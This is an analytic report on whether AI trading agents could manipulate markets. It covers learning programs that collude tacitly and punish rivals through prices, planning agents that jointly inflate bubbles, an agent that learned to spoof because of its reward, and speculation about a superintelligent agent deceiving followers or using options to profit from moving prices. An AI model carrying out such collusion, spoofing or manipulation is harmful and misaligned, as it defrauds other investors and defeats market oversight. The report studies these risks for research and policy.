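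An agent might not need to lie to move prices. On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. It described AI agents replacing so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed and the S&P 500 fell by 38%. Citrini said three times that this was a thought experiment and not a prediction. The next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell by more than 800 points, according to The Daily Perspective's *A Substack Post Spooked Wall Street. That Should Worry All of Us* (2026), an AI-generated article. DoorDash, American Express and Blackstone each lost more than 8%.

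It is hard to say how much of the fall the essay caused, because investors were already nervous about AI. IBM fell the most of any Dow company, but it had a separate reason to fall. Anthropic announced the same day that its software could do much of the work of modernising programs in COBOL, an old language on which part of IBM's business depends. The market-making firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal of the essay based on current employment data.

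Still, the episode suggests that a well-argued story can make many people sell at once even if it contains no false statements. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's terms, the story gave investors a common moment to act. An agent would combine persuasion with prediction if it could predict which story would frighten investors and traded before publishing it. It would have to know what investors were already worried about, since most gloomy essays have no effect on the market.

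### When trading alone is enough

Allen and Gale were most interested in manipulation by trade, which in principle requires only buying and selling, without false statements or other actions to move the price. They proved that a trader with no private information can profit if other investors think the trader might have some. Suppose a large buyer is equally likely to be an informed investor, in which case the share is worth $12, or a manipulator, in which case it is worth $10. A fair price is then $11. A manipulator who bought at an average of $10.50 can sell at $11 and make 50 cents a share.

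Buying at $11 is reasonable because buyers gain $1 half the time and lose $1 half the time. The manipulation only works if informed traders sometimes sell at this stage too, because otherwise an offer to sell would identify the seller as the manipulator.

A reputation for superintelligence would be valuable to a manipulator of this kind. If people believed an agent was nearly always right, they would copy its purchases, and it could occasionally deceive them, though each deception would weaken that belief. Most exchanges also conceal traders' identities, so the agent would need another way to let people know it was buying.

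Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, studied 142 manipulation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought between 1990 and 2001. Most involved small, thinly traded shares outside the main exchanges, and most of the manipulators were people who could plausibly have had private information, such as company insiders and brokers. Many also spread rumours or traded with themselves to make a share look popular. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and fell afterwards. The cases include only manipulators who were caught, so they may be a poor guide to how a very careful one would operate.

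In Aggarwal and Wu's model, manipulation becomes more profitable when there are more traders who have no information of their own and try to infer it from prices, volumes and rumours. This is because these traders compete harder for the shares that the manipulator is selling. A market full of programs that search for signs of informed buying might therefore be easier to manipulate than one with fewer of them. Programs that estimate an asset's value independently would not have this weakness.

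Pushing a price away from value can pay even in large markets. On 2 August 2004 the US bank Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds in about two minutes on an electronic trading system called MTS. MTS required market makers to keep quoting prices within a narrow range, so prices could not fall as quickly as they otherwise would have. Citigroup then bought back €4 billion of bonds before many dealers stopped trading, and made €15 million. The profit was only about 0.14% of the value of the bonds sold, and it depended on a weakness in one system's rules. A superintelligent agent might excel at finding such weaknesses.

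### Losing in one market to win in another

The calculations so far assume that the agent must profit from trading the asset whose price it moves, but options remove that restriction. Suppose an agent buys 100,000 shares and raises the price from $10 to $11, as before, but nobody follows. While the price is $11, the agent uses options to take a position that gains $300,000 if the price falls by a dollar. It then sells its shares, and the price returns to $10. Even if the share trades lose $10,000 after costs, the agent makes $290,000 overall.

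The agent's profit comes from the people on the other side of the options. If they are dealers who hedge, they will sell shares as soon as they take on the position, and the price will start to fall before the agent has sold its own. The scheme therefore works best against people who don't hedge, and where the options market is large compared with the market in the shares. It doesn't need trend followers, so it avoids the main weakness of the feedback-trader scheme.

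India's markets regulator, Sebi, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of this general kind of conduct. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, it barred the firm from the country's securities markets and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million at the time, as unlawful gains. Outlook Business' *Jane Street Barred From India’s Securities Market, Here’s What It Means* describes two alleged tactics: manipulating share indices within the day, and trading aggressively near the end of the session to influence the closing prices that determine option payouts. Sebi called the second "extended marking the close".

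Kotak Neo's *SEBI Bars Jane Street, Freezes ₹4,843 Crore for Market Manipulation*, a broker's summary, says that Jane Street allegedly bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which lifted the Nifty Bank index and encouraged small investors to bet on a further rise. It then allegedly sold in the afternoon. If the allegation is true, a sophisticated firm found it worthwhile to move the index because of its options positions.

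Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the banking shares moved regardless of what the firm did, and that they rose when it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argued that reviews by Sebi and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

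The trades alone may not show whether a firm manipulated the market. A firm that thinks options are too expensive compared with the underlying shares can legitimately buy the shares, bet the other way with options, and unwind both positions later. Its orders will move prices whether or not it wants them to. To tell this apart from manipulation, an investigator has to ask whether the share trades made sense without their effect on the options. This is difficult even when the trader can explain its reasons, and it would be harder if a program had learned the strategy and nobody could explain why it made the trades.

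Sebi lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the money in an escrow account, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. It had since appealed to the tribunal, alleging that Sebi was biased and had withheld documents (Tiwari, *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*). Sebi replied that the firm had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

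In September 2026 Sebi took action against two smaller, related Indian firms. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that the firms allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid shares and profit on options. If the allegations are true, the method does not require a giant firm's resources, at least in thinly traded shares.

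On 9 December 2026 the tribunal partly allowed Jane Street's appeals. It ordered Sebi to supply missing records of the firm's trades and orders, along with anonymised details of the orders on the other side, but refused the firm access to complaints, surveillance alerts and internal deliberations. Joshi reports in *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs* that Sebi has not yet issued a show-cause notice, which would set out formal charges for the firm to answer. More than seventeen months after Sebi's order, there is still no final ruling on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

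## Have learning algorithms discovered manipulation by themselves?

In simulated markets, programs that learn by trial and error have found ways to restrain competition, mislead other traders and inflate prices, although nobody told them to. The most detailed evidence comes from the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. Most of the evidence concerns several programs learning side by side, so it is only indirect evidence about a single dominant agent.

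### How a program learns that greed has consequences

After every action, a Q-learning program updates one entry in its table of expected payoffs:

new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *α* × [*π* + *ρ* × highest *Q* in *s*′]

Here *s* is the situation, *x* is the action, *π* is the profit the program has just made and *s*′ is the next situation. *α* is the weight on new experience, and *ρ* is the value of a profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. The last term lets the program learn about consequences, because an action that leads to a worse situation gets a lower entry even if it made a large profit at the time.

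Here is an invented table for a trader who remembers only how far the price moved in the last round.

| Situation | Entry for a cautious order | Entry for an aggressive order |
|---|---|---|
| The last price moved moderately | 200 | 190 |
| The last price moved sharply | 150 | 170 |

Suppose the last price movement was moderate, *α* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.95. The program places an aggressive order, earns 14 and moves the price sharply. The best entry in its new situation is 170, so the new estimate of the aggressive order's value is 14 + 0.95 × 170 = 175.5, which lowers the order's entry from 190 to 188.55. A cautious order would have earned only 12, but it would have kept the price movement moderate, and its entry would have risen from 200 to 200.2.

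This kind of research began with shops rather than financial markets. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs setting prices for rival sellers could learn to charge more than they would under competition. The programs kept prices high by punishing any program that undercut the others, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers restrain competition without communicating. It should be harder in a financial market, because traders can't see a rival's price as sellers can, only a market price that many people's orders have moved.

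### Two traders with the same secret

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether it could happen anyway. They extended Kyle's model so that two informed traders meet repeatedly. Each round has a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and both traders know what it will be worth. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. These could be small investors who follow price charts, or pension funds protecting themselves against a short-term risk. A market maker sets a single price for everyone, balancing the cost of holding a large position against the need for an accurate price.

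To see why the informed traders might hold back, suppose they know an asset is worth $11, while everyone else expects it to be worth $10. Every 1,000 shares the informed traders buy raises the price by 1 cent, and all orders go through at the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 | $10.67 | $11,111 |
| Both act as a cartel | 25,000 | $10.50 | $12,500 |
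| One cheats on the cartel | 37,500 and 25,000 | $10.63 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

When both traders compete, neither can do better by changing its own order. A cartel buys fewer shares, so each share is more profitable, but each member can then gain $1,563 by cheating for one round. If the other trader responds by competing in the next round, the cheater loses $1,389, which is not quite enough to deter it. Two rounds of competition would cost the cheater about $2,570, even if it values each round's profit 5% less than the previous round's, so the cartel can survive if cheating reliably leads to two rounds of competition.

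Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. Each program used only the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. Neither was given the information that it had a rival. The researchers ran 1,000 separate simulations of each market, each lasting until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds.

### Punishment through prices

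When there was little noise trading, the programs' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. In this model, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competing traders, and the programs earned roughly 10% more.

To find out what kept the programs from competing, Dou and colleagues waited until their strategies had settled, then added an unexpected noise order for one round, which moved the price against the programs. An order about 0.25% as large as a program's usual order had no effect on the programs' next trades. But after orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, to a similar degree in all three cases. In the round after that, they still traded slightly more aggressively than usual. This is close to what economists call a price-trigger strategy, in which traders cooperate until the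 price crosses a threshold and then compete for a while.

In another test, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order than usual. It made more money in that round, at the other program's expense. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The most convincing test removed the last price from the programs' memory. Their extra profit disappeared, so they had evidently been using prices to restrain each other.

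The programs can learn this without any concept of punishment. When a program is not trying actions at random, it chooses the order with the highest entry in its table for the current situation. During the early random trials, aggressive orders do well, so both programs come to rely on them. Each then faces an aggressive rival, and the entries for aggressive orders gradually fall. Eventually, cautious orders have the highest entry in situations where the last price moved only moderately. Cautious orders also keep the next price movement moderate, which returns the programs to the same situation and raises the entry further. After a sharp price movement, aggressive orders still have the highest entry, so the programs trade aggressively, which an observer would see as retaliation.

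### Learning too much from bad luck

Punishment stops working when noise traders have a large effect on prices, because a sharp price movement is then weak evidence of what the other program did. Dou and colleagues also ran their test in a market where noise trading was 1,000 times as variable. When they forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react. Yet both programs earned more in this market than they would have by competing.

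The cause was a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8. If a run of bad luck lowers the program's estimate for the aggressive order to 6, it switches to cautious orders and rarely tries the aggressive one again, so it doesn't correct the mistake. If good luck raises the estimate to 14, the program keeps placing aggressive orders, and their results soon bring the estimate back to about 10. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates. The results of aggressive orders depend more on luck, so the program is more likely to give up on them by mistake. If both programs do this, they compete less and both benefit.

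Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". They had expected that programs might collude in a quiet market, but they write in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that they were surprised to find collusion in a very noisy one. Profits were lowest at intermediate levels of noise, where neither mechanism worked well.

A superintelligent agent would presumably not abandon a good strategy after some bad luck. But in quiet markets, the programs colluded more strongly when given more information about the past, so we can't assume that better learners will compete harder. Earlier research on pricing programs gave mixed results. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, found that some cases of collusion between Q-learning programs disappeared when researchers added noise, and that better learning sometimes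 made collusion harder.

### Who loses, and whether this is manipulation

In the quiet market, each program made about 54 units of money per round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. In the noisy market, the programs earned about the same, but noise traders lost 20 units and the investors who ignored news lost 88. Collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate, whichever mechanism caused it. In the example with the $11 asset, competing traders raise the price to $10.67, while a cartel raises it only to $10.50.

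More competition reduced these effects. As Dou and colleagues increased the number of programs from two to nine, profits moved towards the competitive level and prices became more accurate. Programs that gave less weight to future profits also colluded less in the quiet market, since the threat of punishment had less effect on their choices. In the noisy market, the weight given to future profits made little difference.

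Similar problems can arise among market makers, the traders who provide liquidity. Cont and Xiong (2024) simulated market makers that learned with neural networks and found that they settled on a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce, which makes trading more expensive for everyone who deals with them. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes this result.

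Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, disputes that this is collusion, because colluding means having a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour alone. Under their definition, traders collude if together they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could make a quick gain at the others' expense but doesn't. They accept that the noisy version might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' narrower definition.

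This behaviour is quite different from what people fear a superintelligent trader might do. The programs moved prices towards value, though not as far as competing traders would have. That makes a market less useful, but it doesn't create a bubble or a crash.

### Inflating a price together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second project with Goldstein and Ji, in which programs did push prices beyond the asset's value. The simulated market includes positive-feedback investors, like the followers in De Long and colleagues' model. It also has arbitrageurs, whose capacity to trade against mispricing is limited, and a few informed speculators.

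The speculators in this market use AI planning: they choose actions by working out how those actions will change later situations and rewards. Goldstein contrasts this with the "reactive" Q-learning of the collusion experiments, where programs only respond to past results. When an asset's value rises, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the new value. The positive-feedback investors then buy too. The programs sell together, and the price falls back to value. They can also push a price too low and then buy back. In the experiments, they learned to do this without communicating.

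This is much harder to coordinate than the restraint in the collusion experiments. To see why, suppose two agents split the earlier 100,000-share scheme. Each buys 50,000 shares at an average of $10.50, and followers then raise the price to $11.20. If the agents sell gradually and at the same pace, each gets an average of $10.70 a share and makes $10,000. If one sells all its shares before the other starts, it gets an average of $10.95 and makes $22,500, while the other gets $10.45 and loses $2,500.

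Both agents would therefore like to sell first. A plan to wait and sell together looks good at the start, but once the price is high, each agent has a reason to abandon it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. An agent that expects its partner to sell early has less reason to buy.

Punishment is also weak if a large bubble never forms. If one agent fails to buy its share at the start and the price rises only to $10.50, the other could retaliate by selling, but that would destroy little inflated value. In the collusion experiments, by contrast, the traders had a profitable arrangement in every round and could always suspend it as punishment.

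Dou reports that the planning programs overcame both problems with "compounded price-trigger rules". These resemble the earlier punishment strategy, but Goldstein says that sustaining a whole cycle of buying and selling takes more than punishment. The rules must keep the programs coordinated both while the price rises and while they sell. A program that only reacts to its last result would struggle to stay coordinated, because doing so means giving up some profit now for a sale several steps later. Goldstein reports that such programs did not produce the same pattern.

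The programs settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. This fits the earlier formula for the profit from such a scheme, *k* × *Q* × *F*. If followers buy very little, *F* is close to zero and the programs have nobody to sell to at a high price. Limits on arbitrageurs also matter, because traders who knew the asset's value and had plenty of money could sell as soon as the price rose too far. The result supports the claim that programs that plan can learn to create bubbles when a market has many trend followers and too little money betting against them.

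A single dominant agent would have no partner who might sell first, so it would not need a system of punishment. But it would still have to find enough followers, and it would have to pay for the whole initial purchase itself.

### One agent learning alone

An earlier paper, *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), tested a single agent. Takanobu Mizuta trained it with a genetic algorithm, which creates many strategies, keeps the most profitable and varies them to produce the next set. The agent trained in an artificial market where its orders affected prices. Mizuta had not designed it to manipulate the market, but the best strategy it found was manipulation.

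The artificial market was essential to this result. A program trained only on past prices can learn to predict them but can't discover manipulation, because those prices don't react to its orders. Once a developer adds price impact to make the training more realistic, the program can also learn to use that impact.

Wellman had left open whether a program could learn spoofing without help. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) showed that one could in a simulated market, where a simple reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof. Byrd then adjusted the agent's rewards using a second program, which had been trained to recognise spoofing from an agent with hand-written instructions to spoof. The learning agent stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one than it could have made by spoofing. It had thus learned to manipulate because of its reward,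 and changing the reward prevented this, at least for a form of manipulation that the second program could recognise.

Learning can also lead agents to stabilise a market. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues) compared reinforcement learning traders that had experienced a bubble in training with others that had not. The inexperienced traders bought after short-term price rises, which made bubbles worse. The experienced ones traded more on value and tended to dampen bubbles. Neither group was trying to create a bubble, but a manipulator would need followers like the inexperienced traders.

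### Language models and bubbles

Experiments with language models have so far shown more about how the models follow instructions than about how they manipulate. Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market in which models play value investors, momentum traders, market makers, optimists, pessimists and other roles. Language models respond too slowly for continuous trading, so the market collects each round's orders and settles them together. Each model receives a short instruction stating its aim, which for a speculator is to "profit from market inefficiencies". The models generally kept to their roles, and the simulated markets could produce bubbles as well as accurate prices. A bubble in such a market may therefore result from the mixture of roles that the researcher chose.

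The AI traders in *Dissecting AI Trading*, whose market produced a bubble, shared some human habits. They were more inclined to sell assets that had gained value than assets that had lost it (the disposition effect), and they expected recent price movements to continue. They also traded more when they disagreed more about future prices. Changing their instructions made the bubbles larger or smaller, so firms that deploy such agents might be able to reduce bubbles through the instructions they give.

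Other language models are less prone to bubbles. Henning and colleagues (2025) found that older models created smaller bubbles than people do. Newer reasoning models have traded largely on an asset's underlying value in some experiments. A manipulator would have fewer followers if models like these replaced trend-following investors, but more if models that expect recent price rises to continue became popular. Many of those followers might also react in the same way at the same time.

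### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein considers the results of experiments of this kind "quite credible" as a guide to real financial markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory because they know they are in a study and the stakes are usually small, but AI agents, he argues, "do not know the difference".

He is right that a Q-learning program won't act differently because someone is watching, but its results can also fail to carry over because the real market differs from the simulated one. The program's table records only what was profitable where it trained, and training in a different market would produce a different table. The argument is also weaker for language models. Their training data includes a great deal about bubbles and laboratory markets, so they may recognise a famous experiment from its instructions.

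The programs in the collusion experiments could choose from only 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly smaller than a cartel member's order to slightly larger than a competing trader's. In the example with the $11 asset, the range would be from about 24,170 to 34,170 shares. If both programs chose the largest order, the price would reach only $10.68, so they could not have pushed it above the asset's value even if that had been the best strategy.

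This narrow range also makes the figure of three quarters less impressive than it looks. If both traders in the example chose order sizes at random from those 15, they would earn about $12,060 each on average, which is already 68% of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel's. For the quiet market, the memory test is better evidence than the profits, because the programs learned to compete when they couldn't remember the last price. In the noisy market, high profits may partly reflect the range of orders available, because programs that had learned almost nothing would also have earned them.

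Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take about 3.5 to 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't have to train programs in live markets. Hedge funds often use simulated markets first, much as developers of driverless cars use virtual roads. Newer methods may also need less training. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites experiments by Frick in which a more modern learning method reached above-competitive prices much sooner than standard Q-learning.

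However, a program trained in a simulation could learn to punish and cooperate with its practice opponents, then misread a real rival's actions. The programs in these experiments learned together over millions of rounds, each adapting to the other. Rival firms would train their programs separately and might build quite different simulations. On the other hand, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that firms using similar data or the same underlying model may end up with programs that make similar mistakes.

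The other investors in the simulation are also unusually easy to exploit. Those who ignore news follow the same rule for billions of rounds, however much they lose, and no new competitors enter to take a share of the profits. Real investors can leave, change strategy or run out of money, although the individual investors in Taiwan kept trading through years of losses. The market maker does adapt to what it observes, and the main results held when Dou and colleagues replaced it with a Q-learning program.

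The simulated markets also have no investigators, fines or compliance departments. A trader who risks a ban might avoid a strategy that a program in a simulation would keep using. How much these deterrents would protect real markets depends partly on whether the law can deal with a strategy that nobody intended.

These findings are difficult to check against real trading. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't tell whether learning programs are already restraining competition. Dou and colleagues call their collusion study a proof of concept and say the next step is a model based on real market data. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the study "brings to light one potential adverse effect", and that judging whether AI helps or harms prices overall would take broader research. He added in his slides for the European Central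 Bank forum that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over trading algorithms in many cases.

Long training and small sets of actions are weaker objections when the trader is superintelligent. The Q-learning programs had to find every strategy by trial and error, while a superintelligent agent could start from the published theory of bubbles and work out the rest. But it would still need to know how many real investors would follow a price rise, how soon, and who would bet against them. A simulation can only reflect what its designers assumed about these things, so the agent would have to learn some of them by trading with real money.

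## What did past crashes involving algorithms show?

Several crashes have shown what happens to prices when programs trade in stressed markets. Most of the programs involved followed simple rules, and investigators have not found one whose goal was to cause a crash.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. The most important market that afternoon was for E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index that were each worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

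*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, describes what happened next. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had made a similar sale within the past year, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

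Trading volume can rise without any new buyers, so it is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose an algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If fast firms then start trading contracts among themselves and volume rises to 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to own them.

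On 6 May, high-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts the algorithm sold, building up a combined holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their risk, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster, and the E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

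In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. It was back near its earlier level within about 10 to 25 minutes, depending on the starting point.

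Waddell & Reed's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of the total while the price was recovering. The market could absorb these sales once buyers had returned, which fits the earlier point that a market's depth can matter more than the size of an order.

### Shares for a penny

Many individual shares hit their lowest prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Trading firms had built their programs to stop if prices moved too far, and many of the programs stopped at about 2:45. The firms' staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges might cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some market makers offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Meanwhile, small investors' stop-loss orders were still arriving, and brokers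 had to sell at whatever price they could get.

For some shares, the only offers left were stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers posted to meet an obligation to quote at all times. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

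After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold Accenture shares for a penny got them back, but someone who had sold at half price did not. A trader who had foreseen the penny prices would have had to give up the profit. Such trades were a small part of the market, since more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

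### The dispute over the cause

The official report describes fast traders' selling as part of a chain reaction that began with Waddell & Reed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined those traders more closely in *The Flash Crash*, using records that identified every account trading the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May. They picked out 16 very active accounts whose holdings usually stayed small, and measured how those holdings changed with the price from second to second. As the price plunged, this relationship changed significantly for slower market makers but not for the 16 accounts.

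Kirilenko and colleagues accepted that the crash followed a very large sale, and the regulators had drawn on an early version of their work. They differed from the official report mainly in emphasis. The regulators' staff focused on the fast traders' aggressive selling and the volume it created, while Kirilenko and colleagues stressed that these traders never held large positions. The 16 accounts never had a combined position of more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the short-term intermediaries together never exceeded 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

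Traders can make a crash worse without changing their habits. A firm that always starts selling when it holds 200 contracts does little harm if others are ready to buy, but it can do a lot of harm if nobody is. In an early version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had added to the volatility. The statistics in the published version show that these traders behaved as they usually did, but not how far the price would have fallen without them.

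The fall was also much larger than a sale of this size would normally cause. The 75,000 contracts were only about 3% of a normal day's E-mini volume. With a daily volatility of 2% and *Y* equal to 1, the square-root law predicts a fall of about 0.35%, but the price fell by more than 5%. The law assumes that traders keep replacing the buy orders that a seller uses up, but they stopped doing so on 6 May.

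Even so, the regulators' figures make it difficult to explain the crash without the sale. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors building up or reducing longer-term positions sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. Without Waddell & Reed's 35,000, they would have sold roughly 45,000, slightly fewer than they bought. This is a rough check, because some buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen.

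Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, studied orders timed to the thousandth of a second and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They also found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving later and later around when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, then returned when the labels showed that the reports were late. If so, the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary because heavy trading could have caused the delays.

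Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Arbitrageurs normally connect markets by trading across them, so someone selling in one can indirectly reach buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in one market. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on their research, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

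CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, argued that its market kept absorbing orders "in an orderly fashion" while the stock market was in crisis. It pointed out that E-mini prices moved within a much narrower range each minute than the price of an S&P 500 fund. But the contrast was sharpest between about 2:45 and 2:50, and the E-mini was recovering for most of that time. CME also had an interest in defending its market.

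### The spoofer in Hounslow

Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of manipulation that had contributed to it. His main tool was a program for spoofing the E-mini. According to *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program usually placed four to six very large sell orders, starting at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, it moved the orders too, so that other traders were unlikely to accept them.

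On 6 May Sarao ran this program for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. It changed its orders over 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. The orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In the CFTC's case, he also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He had already spent four months in a London jail and helped the government identify other cheats. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

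Sarao's guilty plea does not settle whether he caused the crash. His program's orders disappeared at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between order imbalances as far from the best price as his and later price movements, and thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing had caused the crash. He also tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times between 2010 and 2015, usually without anything like the crash of 6 May. However, some trading programs may have reacted to his orders and withdrawn. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule this out, partly because outsiders can't inspect the programs that were running that day.

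Sarao is the closest example in these crashes of a trader deliberately exploiting others' reactions. He did so in one of the world's most liquid markets, and the court made him give up almost $12.9 million in gains. But his method relied on many small price movements, and there is no sign that he planned or expected a crash.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Programs could amplify a crash long before high-frequency trading existed. In the 1980s, many large US investors tried to limit their losses with portfolio insurance, which used a formula to set how many index futures to sell as share prices fell. Under a simple version, a fund might hold 60% of its money in shares at today's prices, 50% if prices fell by 5%, and 40% if they fell by 10%. This made cautious investors positive-feedback traders, who sold because prices had fallen and could push them down further.

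On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes what it calls the Cascade Theory of the crash. In this theory, share prices first fell for ordinary economic reasons, and portfolio insurers, who traded by formula, sold futures. The futures became cheap compared with the shares, so arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. Share prices then fell further, and the insurers sold again because their formulas required it.

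Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two economists closely associated with portfolio insurance, objected that insurers had sold only about 0.2% of the market's total value that day, and asked how that could make prices fall by 20%. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) answered that such comparisons underestimate the effect of large sales because they ignore how much faster some markets run than others.

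Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated how much orders moved the prices of individual US shares from 2001 to 2005. They extended the results to five crashes using "business time", which measures time by how often large trading decisions arrive in a market. They estimated that business time passes about 225 times faster in the stock market as a whole than in a less liquid single share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of the daily volume in such a share every day for 225 days.

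| Crash | Sales as a share of average daily volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| October 1987 | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Futures sale three days after the 1987 crash | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 11% | 9.4% |
| 6 May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

The predictions are rough, but much closer than those of the conventional view, which implied a fall of well under 1% in 1987. Relative to their size, the predictions were furthest off for the two fastest crashes. The price fell about three and a half times as far as predicted in the futures sale of 22 October 1987, which the press attributed to George Soros, and more than eight times as far in 2010. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that selling so quickly made the temporary part of the fall larger. Both prices recovered within minutes. A trader who wanted to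 cause a large fall could therefore do it more cheaply by selling quickly, but would have very little time to profit.

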